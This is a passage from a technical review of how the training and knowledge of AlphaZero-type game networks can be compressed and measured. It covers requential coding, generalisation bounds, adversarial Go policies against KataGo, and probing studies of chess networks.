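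Zhang and colleagues propose another remedy, which needs no record of the original training. They encode a few thousand new examples prequentially twice, once starting from the untrained network and once from the trained one. The "information transfer" is the number of bits saved by starting from the trained network. On artificial texts with a preset amount of structure, this measure rose almost in proportion to that amount, with a correlation of about 0.98. It also rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training examples, then levelled off.

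The method can also compare tasks. Within CIFAR-10, telling animals apart took much more information than telling vehicles apart, and about a quarter of the information used for animals was also useful for vehicles. The same method could measure how much of a chess network's knowledge of rook endgames helps in pawn endgames. The result depends on how many new examples are used, so measurements are comparable only if they use the same number.

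### Requential coding: the student proposes and the teacher selects

The prequential code has to encode the exact training data, including details that make no difference to the finished network. If White wins half of all games in some opening, the network needs to learn that rate, but not which games White won. The code still uses 1 bit for each result, however long training continues.

Qiu and colleagues designed requential coding to avoid this cost. It uses two networks, a student, which the code describes, and a teacher, which normally trains on real data. Only the sender has the teacher. The sender and receiver agree on the student's starting weights, its training procedure and a random seed, and then repeat the following steps:

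1. The student generates a numbered list of candidate training batches. Because both sides have the same student and the same seed, they get the same list.
2. The sender uses the teacher to select one candidate. The selection rule ensures that the accepted batches look like random samples from the teacher.
3. The sender records the candidate's number.
4. The receiver looks up this number in the list, and both sides train their copies of the student on that batch.

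The final student can be rebuilt from the recorded numbers alone. If $P_t$ is the student and $Q_t$ the teacher at step $t$, the average code length is at most

$$\sum_t \left[\mathrm{KL}(Q_t \,\|\, P_t) + 2\log_2\!\big(1 + \mathrm{KL}(Q_t \,\|\, P_t)\big) + 5.21\right].$$

The first term dominates for large batches. If the two networks give identical outputs, the sender can always accept the first candidate, and the step takes almost no bits to encode.

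The simplest selection rule, though not the most efficient, can be illustrated with a position that has two moves, A and B. The student gives each move a probability of 50%, while the teacher gives A 90% and B 10%. The sender draws moves from the student's probabilities until one is accepted, always accepting A but accepting B only one time in nine. The accepted move is then A in 90% of cases, matching the teacher's probability. The divergence is 0.53 bits, while the prequential code would need 1 bit to send the same move. If the student learned the teacher's probabilities perfectly, the divergence would fall to zero, but the prequential code would still need 0.47 bits per move.

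Each recorded number takes at least 1 bit, even when the sender accepts the first candidate, so sending one number per move would cancel the saving in this example. The method saves bits when one number selects a whole batch, but the sender then has to examine around $2^{\mathrm{KL}}$ candidates. If teacher and student differ by only 0.001 bits per token (a word, part of a word or another small unit of data), a batch of 500,000 tokens has a divergence of 500 bits, and no computer can go through $2^{500}$ candidates. Smaller batches are faster to encode but add overhead. Qiu and colleagues therefore calculated the code's length without producing the code, by drawing each batch directly from the teacher and adding up the divergences. This takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training. Decoding would take about as long as ordinary training, because the receiver generates only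 the accepted candidates.

### How short are these codes?

Qiu and colleagues trained transformers with 100 million weights on 2 billion tokens of web text or small greyscale images. The prequential codes were longer than the weight files at 32 bits per weight, so they were useless as descriptions of the networks. The requential code length per token was 10 to 100 times lower than the prequential one. The requential code was also shorter than 4 bits per weight, the size an ideal quantizer would reach with no loss of performance, though by a smaller margin on one of the two text datasets. Even the regret, which is not a valid code, was well above the requential length.

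Two changes to the teacher shortened the code further. The sender can average the teacher's weights over recent training steps, so that the student does not have to follow random fluctuations. The sender can also periodically reset the teacher to a copy of the student and train it on real data until it is as good as before. The new teacher is usually closer to the student, so following it takes fewer bits.

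For language models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, the amount that makes best use of a given computing budget, the code took close to 1 bit per weight, and less in larger models. At 1 bit per weight, AlphaGo Zero's network would take 24 million bits, a compression ratio of 32. The rate may not be the same in Go, because AlphaGo Zero's training drew about 60 positions per weight and the network generated its own data.

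Larger models could also have shorter codes. Qiu and colleagues chose a fixed loss and measured how many bits models of different sizes needed to reach it. The models had tens of millions to a billion weights on web text, and 1.7 million to 247 million on two smaller datasets. In each case, the code became shorter as the number of weights grew, and for the largest models it was well below 1 bit per weight. This happens because large models learn more from each example, so the teacher has to correct them less. An ensemble of eight models with averaged predictions also needed a shorter code than a single model to reach the same loss.

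The comparison slightly favours large models, because decoding a large model takes more computation. Qiu and colleagues think it plausible that small models could also have shorter codes if their decoders could use more computation, for example by using a larger model to encode the small model's training data. The results therefore show only that a small model's own training is a less efficient way to describe it, not that it contains more information than a large model with the same loss.

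Requential coding also has limits as a measure of what a finished network contains. The code describes the student exactly but the teacher only approximately. The code can also only grow during training, so it keeps the bits for anything the student learned and later forgot.

### Estimating epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues use both methods to estimate epiplexity, the length of the model part of the best two-part code within a time limit. They train many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data. For each network, they measure the length of the model by either the regret or the requential code, then add the length of the dataset when encoded with the finished network. The estimate is the model length for the network with the smallest total within the time limit.

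The time limit covers decoding as well as use. Training a network of $N$ weights on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ operations, and applying it to a dataset of $\mathcal{D}$ tokens takes about $2N\mathcal{D}$ more. A budget of $6 \times 10^{18}$ operations is just enough to train a network of 150 million weights on 5 billion tokens and apply it to a dataset of 5 billion tokens.

With this budget, Finzi and colleagues compared web text, human chess games from Lichess and small images. Text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess. The images contained the most total information, but more than 99% of it was unpredictable detail. Epiplexity was a tiny part of the total in all three.

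The estimate for chess also depends on how the games are written. In one version of the Lichess data, each record gave the moves and then the final position, which can be derived from the moves using the rules. In the other, the position came first, so the network had to infer which moves could have led to it. The second version was harder to predict and had a higher epiplexity, although both contained the same games. With little computation, the difference disappeared, probably because the networks learned only superficial patterns that both versions share.

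The prequential estimate is usually the larger of the two, but both are small for random strings. The loss never falls on such data, so the area that the regret measures is almost zero, and the teacher learns nothing that would make its predictions differ from the student's. Subtracting the bits needed to encode the data is essential. Qiu and colleagues found that the full prequential code gave similar values for random strings, images and text, because it also includes the bits needed to encode everything unpredictable in the data.

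### Applying the codes to self-play

There appears to be no published measurement of this kind for an AlphaZero-type network. The Lichess estimates come from human games, and the closest self-play result is from Liu and colleagues, who studied language models that write their own programming tasks. The rest of this section is therefore reasoning from the definitions, with AlphaGo Zero as the example, and no experiment has confirmed it.

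The regret is a problematic measure for self-play because the targets change during training. The labels in an image dataset stay fixed, but the first self-play games consist of random moves, most of which the final policy gives a low probability. The untrained policy encodes such a move in about 8.5 bits. If the final policy gives a typical one a probability of 1 in 10,000, it needs 13.3 bits to encode the same move. The early games then contribute −4.8 bits per move to the regret, which wrongly suggests that the network lost information as it got better at Go.

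Yang and colleagues assume that the regret is never negative, since a network trained on all the data should fit it at least as well as earlier versions did. This assumption can fail for an AlphaZero-type network because older games are dropped from its training data over time, as *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) also describes.

A researcher could get around this by saving the last 500,000 games, about 100 million moves, as a fixed dataset and training a new network on it from scratch. If encoding a move took an average of 2.5 bits during training and 2.0 bits with the final network (both figures are invented), the regret would be 50 million bits, or about 2 bits per weight. This would estimate how much a network can learn from a strong player's games, but would leave out the training that produced that player.

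The network also helps generate the games it trains on. The receiver can use the current network, the search program and the seed to play the next games, and the rules to score them, so the sender doesn't have to send them. The prequential code for the whole run is then just the training program and its seed, at most about 8 million bits under the earlier assumptions.

If the receiver is not allowed to run the search, the training process closely resembles requential coding. The policy $p$ is the student and generates candidate moves. The search probabilities $\pi$ are the teacher. The sender uses them to select a candidate and records the selection, which takes about $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p)$ bits per move. Tree search suits the teacher's role because a good teacher should be better than the student but not too different from it, and the search starts from the policy's output and improves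 on it a little each time.

| What the receiver may run | What the sender must send | Size in bits | Multiplications for the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with search, and training | Program and seed | At most 8 million | About $10^{22}$ |
| Self-play without search, and training | Program, seed and accepted moves | 8 million + 980 million × average divergence | About $5 \times 10^{19}$ |
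| The finished network | Weights at 32 bits | 770 million | None before play starts |

The recorded selections store the outcome of the search, so the receiver needs one evaluation per move instead of 1,600. Most of the remaining work is training, and total computation falls by a factor of about 300. The number of bits needed to record the selections depends on how often the search and the policy differ. The code is shorter than the plain weight file only if the average divergence is below about 0.78 bits per move. At 0.1 bits per move, the code would total 106 million bits, a compression ratio of 7.

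The divergence could be relatively high because of how AlphaGo Zero chose its moves. After move 30, it almost always played the most-visited move. When the teacher puts all its probability on one move, the sender has no choice of which move to send, and the divergence becomes $-\log_2 p$ of that move, which is exactly its prequential code length. In a 200-move game, this affects 170 moves. Using the original visit counts as the teacher would shorten the code, but would also change the games and probably the strength of the resulting player.

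The student would differ from AlphaGo Zero's network in any case, because it would learn from single moves that the search accepted, while AlphaGo Zero's network learned from the full search probabilities in the first 30 moves of each game. The code would also include everything the network learned from weak early games and later lost.

A measurement that avoids much of this would use the finished network as a fixed teacher. A new student starts from random weights and plays against itself, with the finished network's policy selecting the moves. Adding up the divergences gives the length of a code for the student, which excludes the strategies that AlphaGo Zero had abandoned. The experiment needs the weights of a finished network but no record of its training. Because the teacher is already trained, the experiment takes about a third more computation than training the student alone. The student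 must also learn to evaluate positions, which it can do from the results of these games. Those results add no bits to the code when the games end under the rules. A match between the student and the original network, with and without search, would then show how much playing strength is lost with the shorter description.

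## Does a shorter description predict better results on new positions?

The length of a network's compressed code shows how few bits are enough to rebuild the player. This length would be more useful if it also helped predict how the player handles new positions. One argument that it should is that few networks have short descriptions, so one that fits a lot of data is unlikely to do so by luck.

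### Why short descriptions rarely fit by luck

There are fewer than $2^{s+1}$ strings of at most $s$ bits, so fewer than $2^{s+1}$ networks can have a description that short. Call a network bad if it gives the wrong answer in more than 1% of positions. A given bad network answers $n$ randomly chosen positions correctly with a probability below $0.99^n$. The probability that any bad network with a short description gets through is therefore below

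$$2^{s+1} \times 0.99^n .$$

Each position lowers the exponent of 2 by 0.0145, so about 69 positions offset one bit of description. With 100,000 positions and descriptions of up to 1,000 bits, the limit is about $2^{-449}$, so a network with such a short description that fits all the positions is almost certainly not bad. With the same number of positions and descriptions of up to a million bits, the limit is far above 1, so a perfect fit doesn't guarantee that the network isn't bad.

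Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, turn this argument into a theorem about neural networks. They define a small programming language with loops, conditions and basic arithmetic, and convert each program into a network that gives the same answers for all inputs up to a chosen limit. Their code for the weights stores a repeated stretch of weights once, with the number of repetitions, so a short program becomes a network with a short description. They prove that, of the networks that fit $n$ random examples, the one with the shortest description has an error rate on new examples at most of the order of $1/n$.

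In one example, the inputs are random numbers between 1 and $N$, and the labels give whether each is prime. The network doesn't need a definition of a prime. With $n$ training examples, its error rate is at most of the order of $(\ln N)/n$. Always answering "not prime" is wrong only about once in $\ln N$ cases, so the bound becomes informative when $n$ is much larger than $(\ln N)^2$. For numbers up to a million, $(\ln N)^2$ is about 190, but the theorem leaves out a constant factor that may be large. With a fraction $\rho$ of the labels corrupted, the error rate is of the order of $\rho + 1/n$.

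The theorem doesn't give a practical way to find this network. Ordinary training doesn't minimize description length, and in the experiment by Shaw and colleagues, training failed to find a known short solution even when the objective rewarded shorter descriptions.

### A bound for networks that make some errors

A trained network rarely fits everything, so a more useful bound compares its error rate on the training data with its error rate on new data. Qiu and colleagues give a standard version:

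$$R \le \hat R + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{L \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

Here $\hat R$ is the average loss on the $n$ training examples, and $R$ is the expected loss on a new one. $L$ is the network's description length in bits, $\Delta$ is the largest possible loss, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. Halving the gap requires a description a quarter as long or four times as many examples.

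The table applies the bound to AlphaGo Zero's network, with each error counted as a loss of 1 and $\delta$ set to 1%. It lists the largest possible gap in percentage points. A dash means the formula gives more than 100, which rules out nothing. The 24 million bits are based on 1 bit per weight, a figure from language models that no one has measured for Go.

| Description length | 500,000 examples | 4.9 million | 100 million | 980 million |
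|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 million bits (plain file) | – | – | – | 52 |
| 24 million bits (1 bit per weight) | – | – | 29 | 9.2 |
| 8 million bits (training program) | – | 75 | 17 | 5.3 |

The two columns on the right count every position as an example, from the last 500,000 games and from the whole run. The two on the left count each game as one example. The choice matters a great deal because the bound requires independent examples. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share a result, so 200 of them provide much less evidence than 200 positions from different games.

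Self-play also breaks the bound's assumption that training examples are independent, and counting games rather than positions doesn't fix this. The network plays the games it learns from, so each game depends on what the network learned from earlier ones. The bound also assumes that training examples and new positions come from one fixed distribution, but the distribution shifts during training from random moves to expert play. Games against a human or a different program will reach other positions again.

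The remaining conditions are easier to meet. Researchers must choose the code before seeing the data, and the loss must have an upper limit. The code length $-\log_2 p$ of a move has no upper limit, because a policy can give the move that the search chose a probability close to zero. Mixing a small amount of a uniform distribution into the policy gives it one. Even then, the bound applies only to predicting the kind of label used in training. If the labels are the search's preferred moves, a small error rate means that the network usually agrees with the search on new positions, and the search can be wrong.

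For a finished player, testing on new positions is often a better method. If the network was complete before anyone chose the test positions, $L$ drops out of the formula. With 10,000 independent positions, the measured error rate is then at most 1.5 percentage points too low, again with 99% confidence. A bound based on description length is useful mainly when no new data are available, or for explaining why training worked.

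### Better codes give better guarantees

Most bounds of this kind have been useless for large networks because the known descriptions were too long. Qiu and colleagues obtained much tighter ones with requential coding, which records only how a teacher selects samples from the student's own output. For language models, they use a related bound in which the allowance for new text is

$$C \ln V + (\Sigma + \sqrt 2)\sqrt C, \qquad C \approx \frac{L \ln 2}{D} .$$

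$D$ is the number of training tokens, $V$ is the number of different tokens, and $\Sigma$ depends on how much the loss varies. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and trains on 20 tokens per weight. If we leave out $\Sigma$, the allowance is 2.9 bits per token for a code of 4 bits per weight and 0.9 bits per token for a code of 1 bit per weight.

Qiu and colleagues compared their requential bounds with those from a hypothetical quantizer that stores every weight in 4 bits without loss. When they trained models of different sizes on the same 2 billion tokens, the requential bound improved with size, as did the loss on new data. The quantizer's bound was competitive only for small models. When they increased the data with model size, at 20 tokens per weight, the requential bound again beat the quantizer's and became tighter for larger models. Except in the smallest models, the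 code length per weight fell as a power of model size. If that trend continues, the guaranteed gap will shrink towards zero.

This supports the link between short descriptions and generalisation, but the guarantee applies to the student, whereas the test losses come from normally trained models.

Another experiment repeated the same 100 million tokens many times during training. The training loss kept falling, but the allowance rose faster, so the bound was best after about one pass through the data. Qiu and colleagues interpret this as predicting overfitting. But part of this result comes from the method, because a requential code can only grow during training. Once there are no new tokens, the allowance must rise whether or not the model is memorizing anything.

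### Does the regret track generalisation?

Yang and colleagues tested the link directly on image networks, using the regret. The regret limits the description length of the weights, on average, if two conditions hold. The network must fit its training labels almost perfectly, and those labels must be at least as probable under the network's predictions as they are among all the label sets that would have led to the same weights. No one can check the second condition directly for a large network.

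The experiments covered 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 99 trained on CIFAR-100, a similar image set with 100 classes. The networks varied in depth, batch size and other settings. The generalisation gap is the difference between a network's performance on training images and on new ones. On CIFAR-10, its correlation with the regret was 0.92, whether the gap was measured in loss or in error rate. On CIFAR-100, the correlation was also above 0.9. Three of the CIFAR-100 networks had a negative regret, which can't be a description length. All three classified fewer than a quarter of their training images correctly.

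These figures measure how well a straight line fits. The relationship is looser by rank. Kendall's coefficient, which compares networks in pairs, was 0.68 between regret and the gap in loss, so, ignoring ties, the network with the higher regret had the larger gap in 84% of pairs. The best competing measure, based on how much information the network's layers retain about the images, reached 0.64. Regret's lead was larger for the gap in error rate, at 0.69 against 0.54.

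The high correlation between the regret and the generalisation gap is partly expected, because the two are calculated in similar ways. The regret is the sum of the losses on each block of images before the network trains on it, minus the final loss on the training images. The generalisation gap is the loss on new images minus the same final training loss. A network that predicts unseen images badly will therefore tend to score high on both, however long its description is.

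Yang and colleagues also derive a bound on the number of test errors, but it turns out to be empty. Their code describes both the weights and which of the $m+n$ images were the $m$ training images, and the second part alone takes

$$\log_2 \binom{m+n}{m}$$

bits, or about 39,000 for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. For a network with no training errors, the bound allows any number of test errors whose chance of all landing in the test set is at least $\delta/2$ divided by $\binom{m+n}{m}$, or even less if the regret is positive. The chance that errors on all $n$ test images do so is $1/\binom{m+n}{m}$, which is always larger. The bound therefore permits a network to get every test image wrong, and the same calculation gives this result for networks with training errors. The evidence for the regret lies in the experiments.

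A small gap between results on old and new positions also doesn't mean that a network plays well. An untrained policy predicts both equally badly, so it has almost no gap and almost no regret. The smallest of Ruoss and colleagues' three main chess networks had the highest compression ratio and the lowest rating. Description length can help predict results on new positions only among networks that fit the training data about equally well.

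### How much could a network memorize?

A network's capacity, the number of bits it can store, is different from the number of bits it has stored. *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) measured capacity by training language models on random strings. These strings have no general pattern, so if a trained model can encode them in fewer bits, the reduction must come from memorization. As more strings were added, the total reduction levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. With ordinary text, models memorized particular passages until they reached capacity, then held less information about individual passages and began to generalize.

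At the same rate, AlphaGo Zero's 24 million weights could hold about 86 million bits. Recording the moves of its last 500,000 games without any prediction takes 850 million bits, so the network could memorize roughly a tenth of those moves and would have had to rely on patterns for the rest.

But the rate may be quite different for a game network. Morris and colleagues studied transformers, while AlphaGo Zero's network is convolutional and applies the same small filters at every point of the board. Memorizing random strings also takes many repetitions, and AlphaGo Zero trained on each position only about 1.5 times on average. The chess transformers of Ruoss and colleagues are closer to the models that Morris and colleagues measured, but they don't show a clear threshold either. A network with 7 million weights overfitted on 10,000 games, although its capacity would be only 25 million bits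 at the rate Morris and colleagues measured, and the labels, at 7 bits each, took about 107 million. The labels overlap heavily, so their information content could be much lower, but no one has measured it.

Qiu and colleagues note that modern language models usually train on too little data to fill their capacity. Their codes of around 1 bit per weight are consistent with that. A network's capacity, like its plain file size, doesn't depend on how much the network has learned.

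### The same chess games in a different order

Finzi and colleagues found a case in which the network that stored more did better, contrary to the argument so far for short descriptions. They compared two formats for Lichess games, and epiplexity was higher when the final position came before the moves than when it came after them.

They then took a network with 10 million weights from each format and trained it further on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The first task was to solve Lichess puzzles rated above 2,000. The second was to sort positions into nine classes, from clearly lost to clearly won, according to Stockfish's evaluation. The two networks did about equally well on the puzzles, but the position-first network was considerably more accurate on the evaluation task.

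Finzi and colleagues suggest that predicting moves from a final position forces the network to learn more about what the arrangement of pieces means. That knowledge would help with evaluation, which also starts from a board position.

This doesn't contradict the preference for short descriptions, because that preference applies to networks that fit the same data equally well. The two formats are different prediction tasks, and a network that stored no more than the moves-first network would presumably predict the position-first records worse. Among networks that predict those records equally well, the one with the shorter description still has the better guarantee.

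A simpler explanation is that familiarity with the format could have produced the advantage in one task and the tie in the other, although the further training should have reduced its effect. The evaluation examples begin with a board, like the position-first records, whereas the moves-first network had always seen moves before the board. The puzzles are sequences of moves, which suits the moves-first network better. Training a third network on records that start with a board but require little inference would help to separate the two explanations. Finzi and colleagues also caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better results on any particular task, since the stored structure may be irrelevant to it.

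### Opponents that leave the training distribution

The bounds above concern averages over positions like those in training. An opponent who is trying to win can look for the exceptions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to do this by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which learns from self-play much as AlphaZero does. During its search, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the weights.

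The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then prohibited such passes and trained a second adversary, which got KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group and then captured the whole ring. It won 72% of games even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move.

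Both adversaries lose to amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo. Skilled humans can also learn the ring attack and beat several superhuman programs with it. Idealised forms of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's self-play training evidently had not reached that point.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For the first, they attacked networks that KataGo's developer had already trained with some self-play games starting from hand-made positions with such rings, initially 0.08% of all games. For the second, they trained their own version of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence, in which 18% of the defender's games were against the latest adversary. For the third, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which they trained to professional strength.

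| KataGo's defence | Attack | KataGo's search per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| Hand-made positions (December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions (December 2023) | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| More hand-made positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New ring attack | 512 | 81% |
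| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |

The defences worked against the attacks KataGo had trained against. After nine rounds, it beat all the earlier adversaries in most games, given a moderate amount of search. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, still found a ring attack that worked. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. The vision transformer also lost to ring attacks, so convolutional layers are not the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that both sides misjudge in the same way.

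A bound on the average error can't exclude such failures. If rings decide 0.08% of the games in the training distribution, losing all of them raises the share of games a network loses by at most 0.08 percentage points. The smallest gap in the table for AlphaGo Zero was 5.3 points, more than 60 times as large. A much shorter description would tighten the bound, but the bound no longer applies when an opponent steers every game towards a ring, because that changes the distribution.

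The correct defence also appears to have a short description, so its length is unlikely to explain the failure. Tseng and colleagues point out that people can easily explain to a novice how to defend against the ring attack, and the novice can then handle its variations. KataGo trained on many examples but still did not generalise reliably from one shape of ring to the next.

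## What have researchers found inside trained game networks?

In Othello, a move turns over every enemy disc in an unbroken line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. One program can state this rule once, for all directions and distances. Another can list all 1,036 cases on an 8 × 8 board separately, for example that a new disc on a1 and an old one on c1 turn over an enemy disc on b1. Both programs update every position correctly, so it is impossible to tell from the output which one is running.

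The description length of a network doesn't reveal this either. Of two weight files that both compress to 24 million bits, one could hold a few general concepts and the other many special cases. To find out, researchers have to look inside the networks or test them on positions where the two would respond differently, as the adversaries did with KataGo.

When a network evaluates a position, each layer turns the numbers from the previous layer into new ones, called activations. A probe is a small model trained separately to predict some feature of the position from these activations. In an intervention, researchers change the activations and record how the network's choice of move changes. A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about the feature, but showing that the network uses that information requires an intervention.

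### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* probed the chess network at many points during a million training steps. The probes tested for the terms that the engine Stockfish 8 uses to evaluate a position, such as king safety and mobility, and for 116 more specific features, such as forks and pins. Each probe was a weighted sum of one layer's activations, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. The researchers trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and checked them on other positions.

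Many of the probes worked well, even though AlphaZero had never seen a human game. From step 64,000 onwards, a probe halfway through the network explained more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Many concepts became easier to predict from about step 32,000, and the network's preferred openings changed rapidly around the same time. The network's value estimates depended mainly on material early in training, and king safety and mobility became important much later. A second training run gave similar results.

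The board already determines facts such as whether a player can capture the queen, so the layers only make these facts easier to extract. To measure how much easier, the researchers also trained probes directly on the network's input, and these did worse for many concepts. Threats were easiest to predict from an early layer and much harder to predict from later ones, so the network probably uses them as an intermediate step.

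A concept that applies to many positions could save a lot of bits, but a probe's accuracy doesn't show how many. The probe may have found something that only correlates with the concept. A failed probe is also hard to interpret, because the penalty on its weights can make it miss a concept that is spread over many activations. The researchers mention minimum description length probing as a possible improvement, which measures how many bits it takes to encode the concept's values given the activations. The result would be in the same unit as a network's description length, but it wouldn't show how much of the weight file the concept takes up.

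### Concepts taught to grandmasters

Probes can only find concepts that someone has thought of testing. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for unfamiliar ones. They took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred in a position and compared it with a weaker line from the same search. They then looked for a list of numbers $v$, with as few large entries as possible, that satisfies

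$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

at every step $t$, where $z_t^{+}$ are the activations along the preferred line and $z_t^{-}$ those along the weaker one. Such a $v$ stands for something that increases when AlphaZero follows its plan. For plans that prevent something, the inequality is reversed.

Schut and colleagues tried to teach each candidate to an earlier version of AlphaZero, using example positions, and then tested that version on new examples. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They also removed any that were not more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games, which eliminated 27.1% of the rest.

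Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. They first worked on puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally worked on new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
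| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one of the puzzles, AlphaZero moves a bishop to g5, then retreats it to e3 when a pawn attacks it. The grandmaster moved the bishop to e3 directly. But the pawn's advance weakens Black's king, which makes possible a queen sacrifice a few moves later that would otherwise lose.

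Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error seems too small, because these counts imply at least 0.3 if each concept is one independent observation. The gain would still be statistically significant at the 5% level if the true standard error is close to 0.3. No comparison group studied unrelated puzzles, so part of the gain may have come from easier puzzles in the final round or from a general habit of looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

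In an earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the researchers also shifted AlphaZero's activations slightly towards the vector of a known strategic theme, and the network solved more puzzles on that theme. This is better evidence than a probe provides that the network uses such concepts, though the researchers tested only human themes, not the newly discovered concepts.

The four puzzles that a grandmaster studied for each new concept fit into about 1,150 bits. A chess position needs at most 237 bits, since each of the 64 squares is either empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, and a ten-move solution needs about 50 more. But the puzzles convey the concept in so few bits only to someone who already knows a great deal about chess, and a beginner would learn little from them, so this doesn't show that the concept takes up only 1,150 bits of the weight file.

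### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

A network that has learned to look ahead could use one procedure in many positions instead of storing a pattern for each. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, searched for such a procedure in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They studied its policy network without tree search. The network is a transformer with 109 million weights and separate activations for each of the 64 squares.

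Researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles, from a set of 900,000, that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran the original puzzle again, but replaced the activations of a single square in one layer with those from the changed position.

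One of the most sensitive squares was the one where the player's next move would land after the opponent's reply. Replacing that square's activations in layer 10 had an average effect on the probability of the correct first move equivalent to a drop from 50% to 13%. Apart from the changed square and the square where the first move lands, the most sensitive remaining square had a much smaller effect, equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%. A probe could also predict where the later move would land in 92% of the puzzles, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

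These results show that Leela's network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one, at least in difficult puzzles that it solves. Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that the network considers several lines. It also found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this depends heavily on the position.

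Look-ahead doesn't necessarily make the weight file compact. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between squares) that follow the moves of a knight, 27 that follow a bishop and 29 that follow a rook. A transformer of this size has about 98,000 weights per head, so these 78 heads contain around 7.7 million weights, or 7% of the network. The rules for moving these pieces fit into a few lines. The heads probably do other things too, but a code that described their shared pattern only once might save a lot of space.

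It is also unclear whether the network has one general procedure for looking ahead or several for different situations. The evidence of looking ahead was stronger in puzzles where the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to, typically after a sacrifice. Jenner and colleagues suggest that some parts of the network may specialize in sacrifices.

The same uncertainty arises with transformers that learn Othello from lists of moves alone. Jenner and colleagues mention earlier research showing that these networks can learn to track the board. Reading off the discs with a probe doesn't reveal whether the network applies the general rule or many local ones, because both produce the same board. One could test this by withholding some of the 1,036 cases from training. A network with the general rule should still handle them, whereas one with only local rules should fail.

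Networks can do well without a general procedure. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, cite a study in which neural networks did arithmetic by combining many rules of thumb. They found that even a working look-ahead in Leela's network doesn't always determine the move.

Sandmann and colleagues calculated which move the network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In many puzzles, a middle layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated the tests for look-ahead. The future moves were still present in the activations and affected the output, although the effects were somewhat smaller. In 87% of these puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead.

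Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers had learned a preference for safe play that is usually sensible. To test this, they shifted the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more than before and failed 129 it had solved before the change. A search with the original training settings put 93% of its visits, on average, on the correct move, so the training objective did not cause the forgetting.

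The shift consists of 768 numbers, or about 25,000 bits at 32 bits each. The network's weights take up about 3.5 billion bits, so the shift adds only 0.0007% to the file, but it changed the network's answers to more than 600 of the 10,000 puzzles. Two networks with almost the same compression ratio can therefore play quite differently, even if both contain the same look-ahead. The shifted network might well play worse in ordinary positions, where caution usually works better.

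### Common and rare positions

Every game of chess begins from the same position, but most positions late in a game never occur again. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) studied how this difference in frequency affects what AlphaZero-type networks learn. They used networks of different sizes for Connect Four, Pentago, checkers and Oware, a game in which players capture seeds.

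In Connect Four and Pentago, the frequency of positions followed Zipf's law, which is best known from the frequency of words. The $n$th most common position appears with a frequency proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n^{\alpha}},$$

where $\alpha$ was between about 0.8 and 1.0. Neumann and Gros attribute this to the way games branch out from the starting position. Random play produces a similar curve, so the pattern doesn't depend on strategy.

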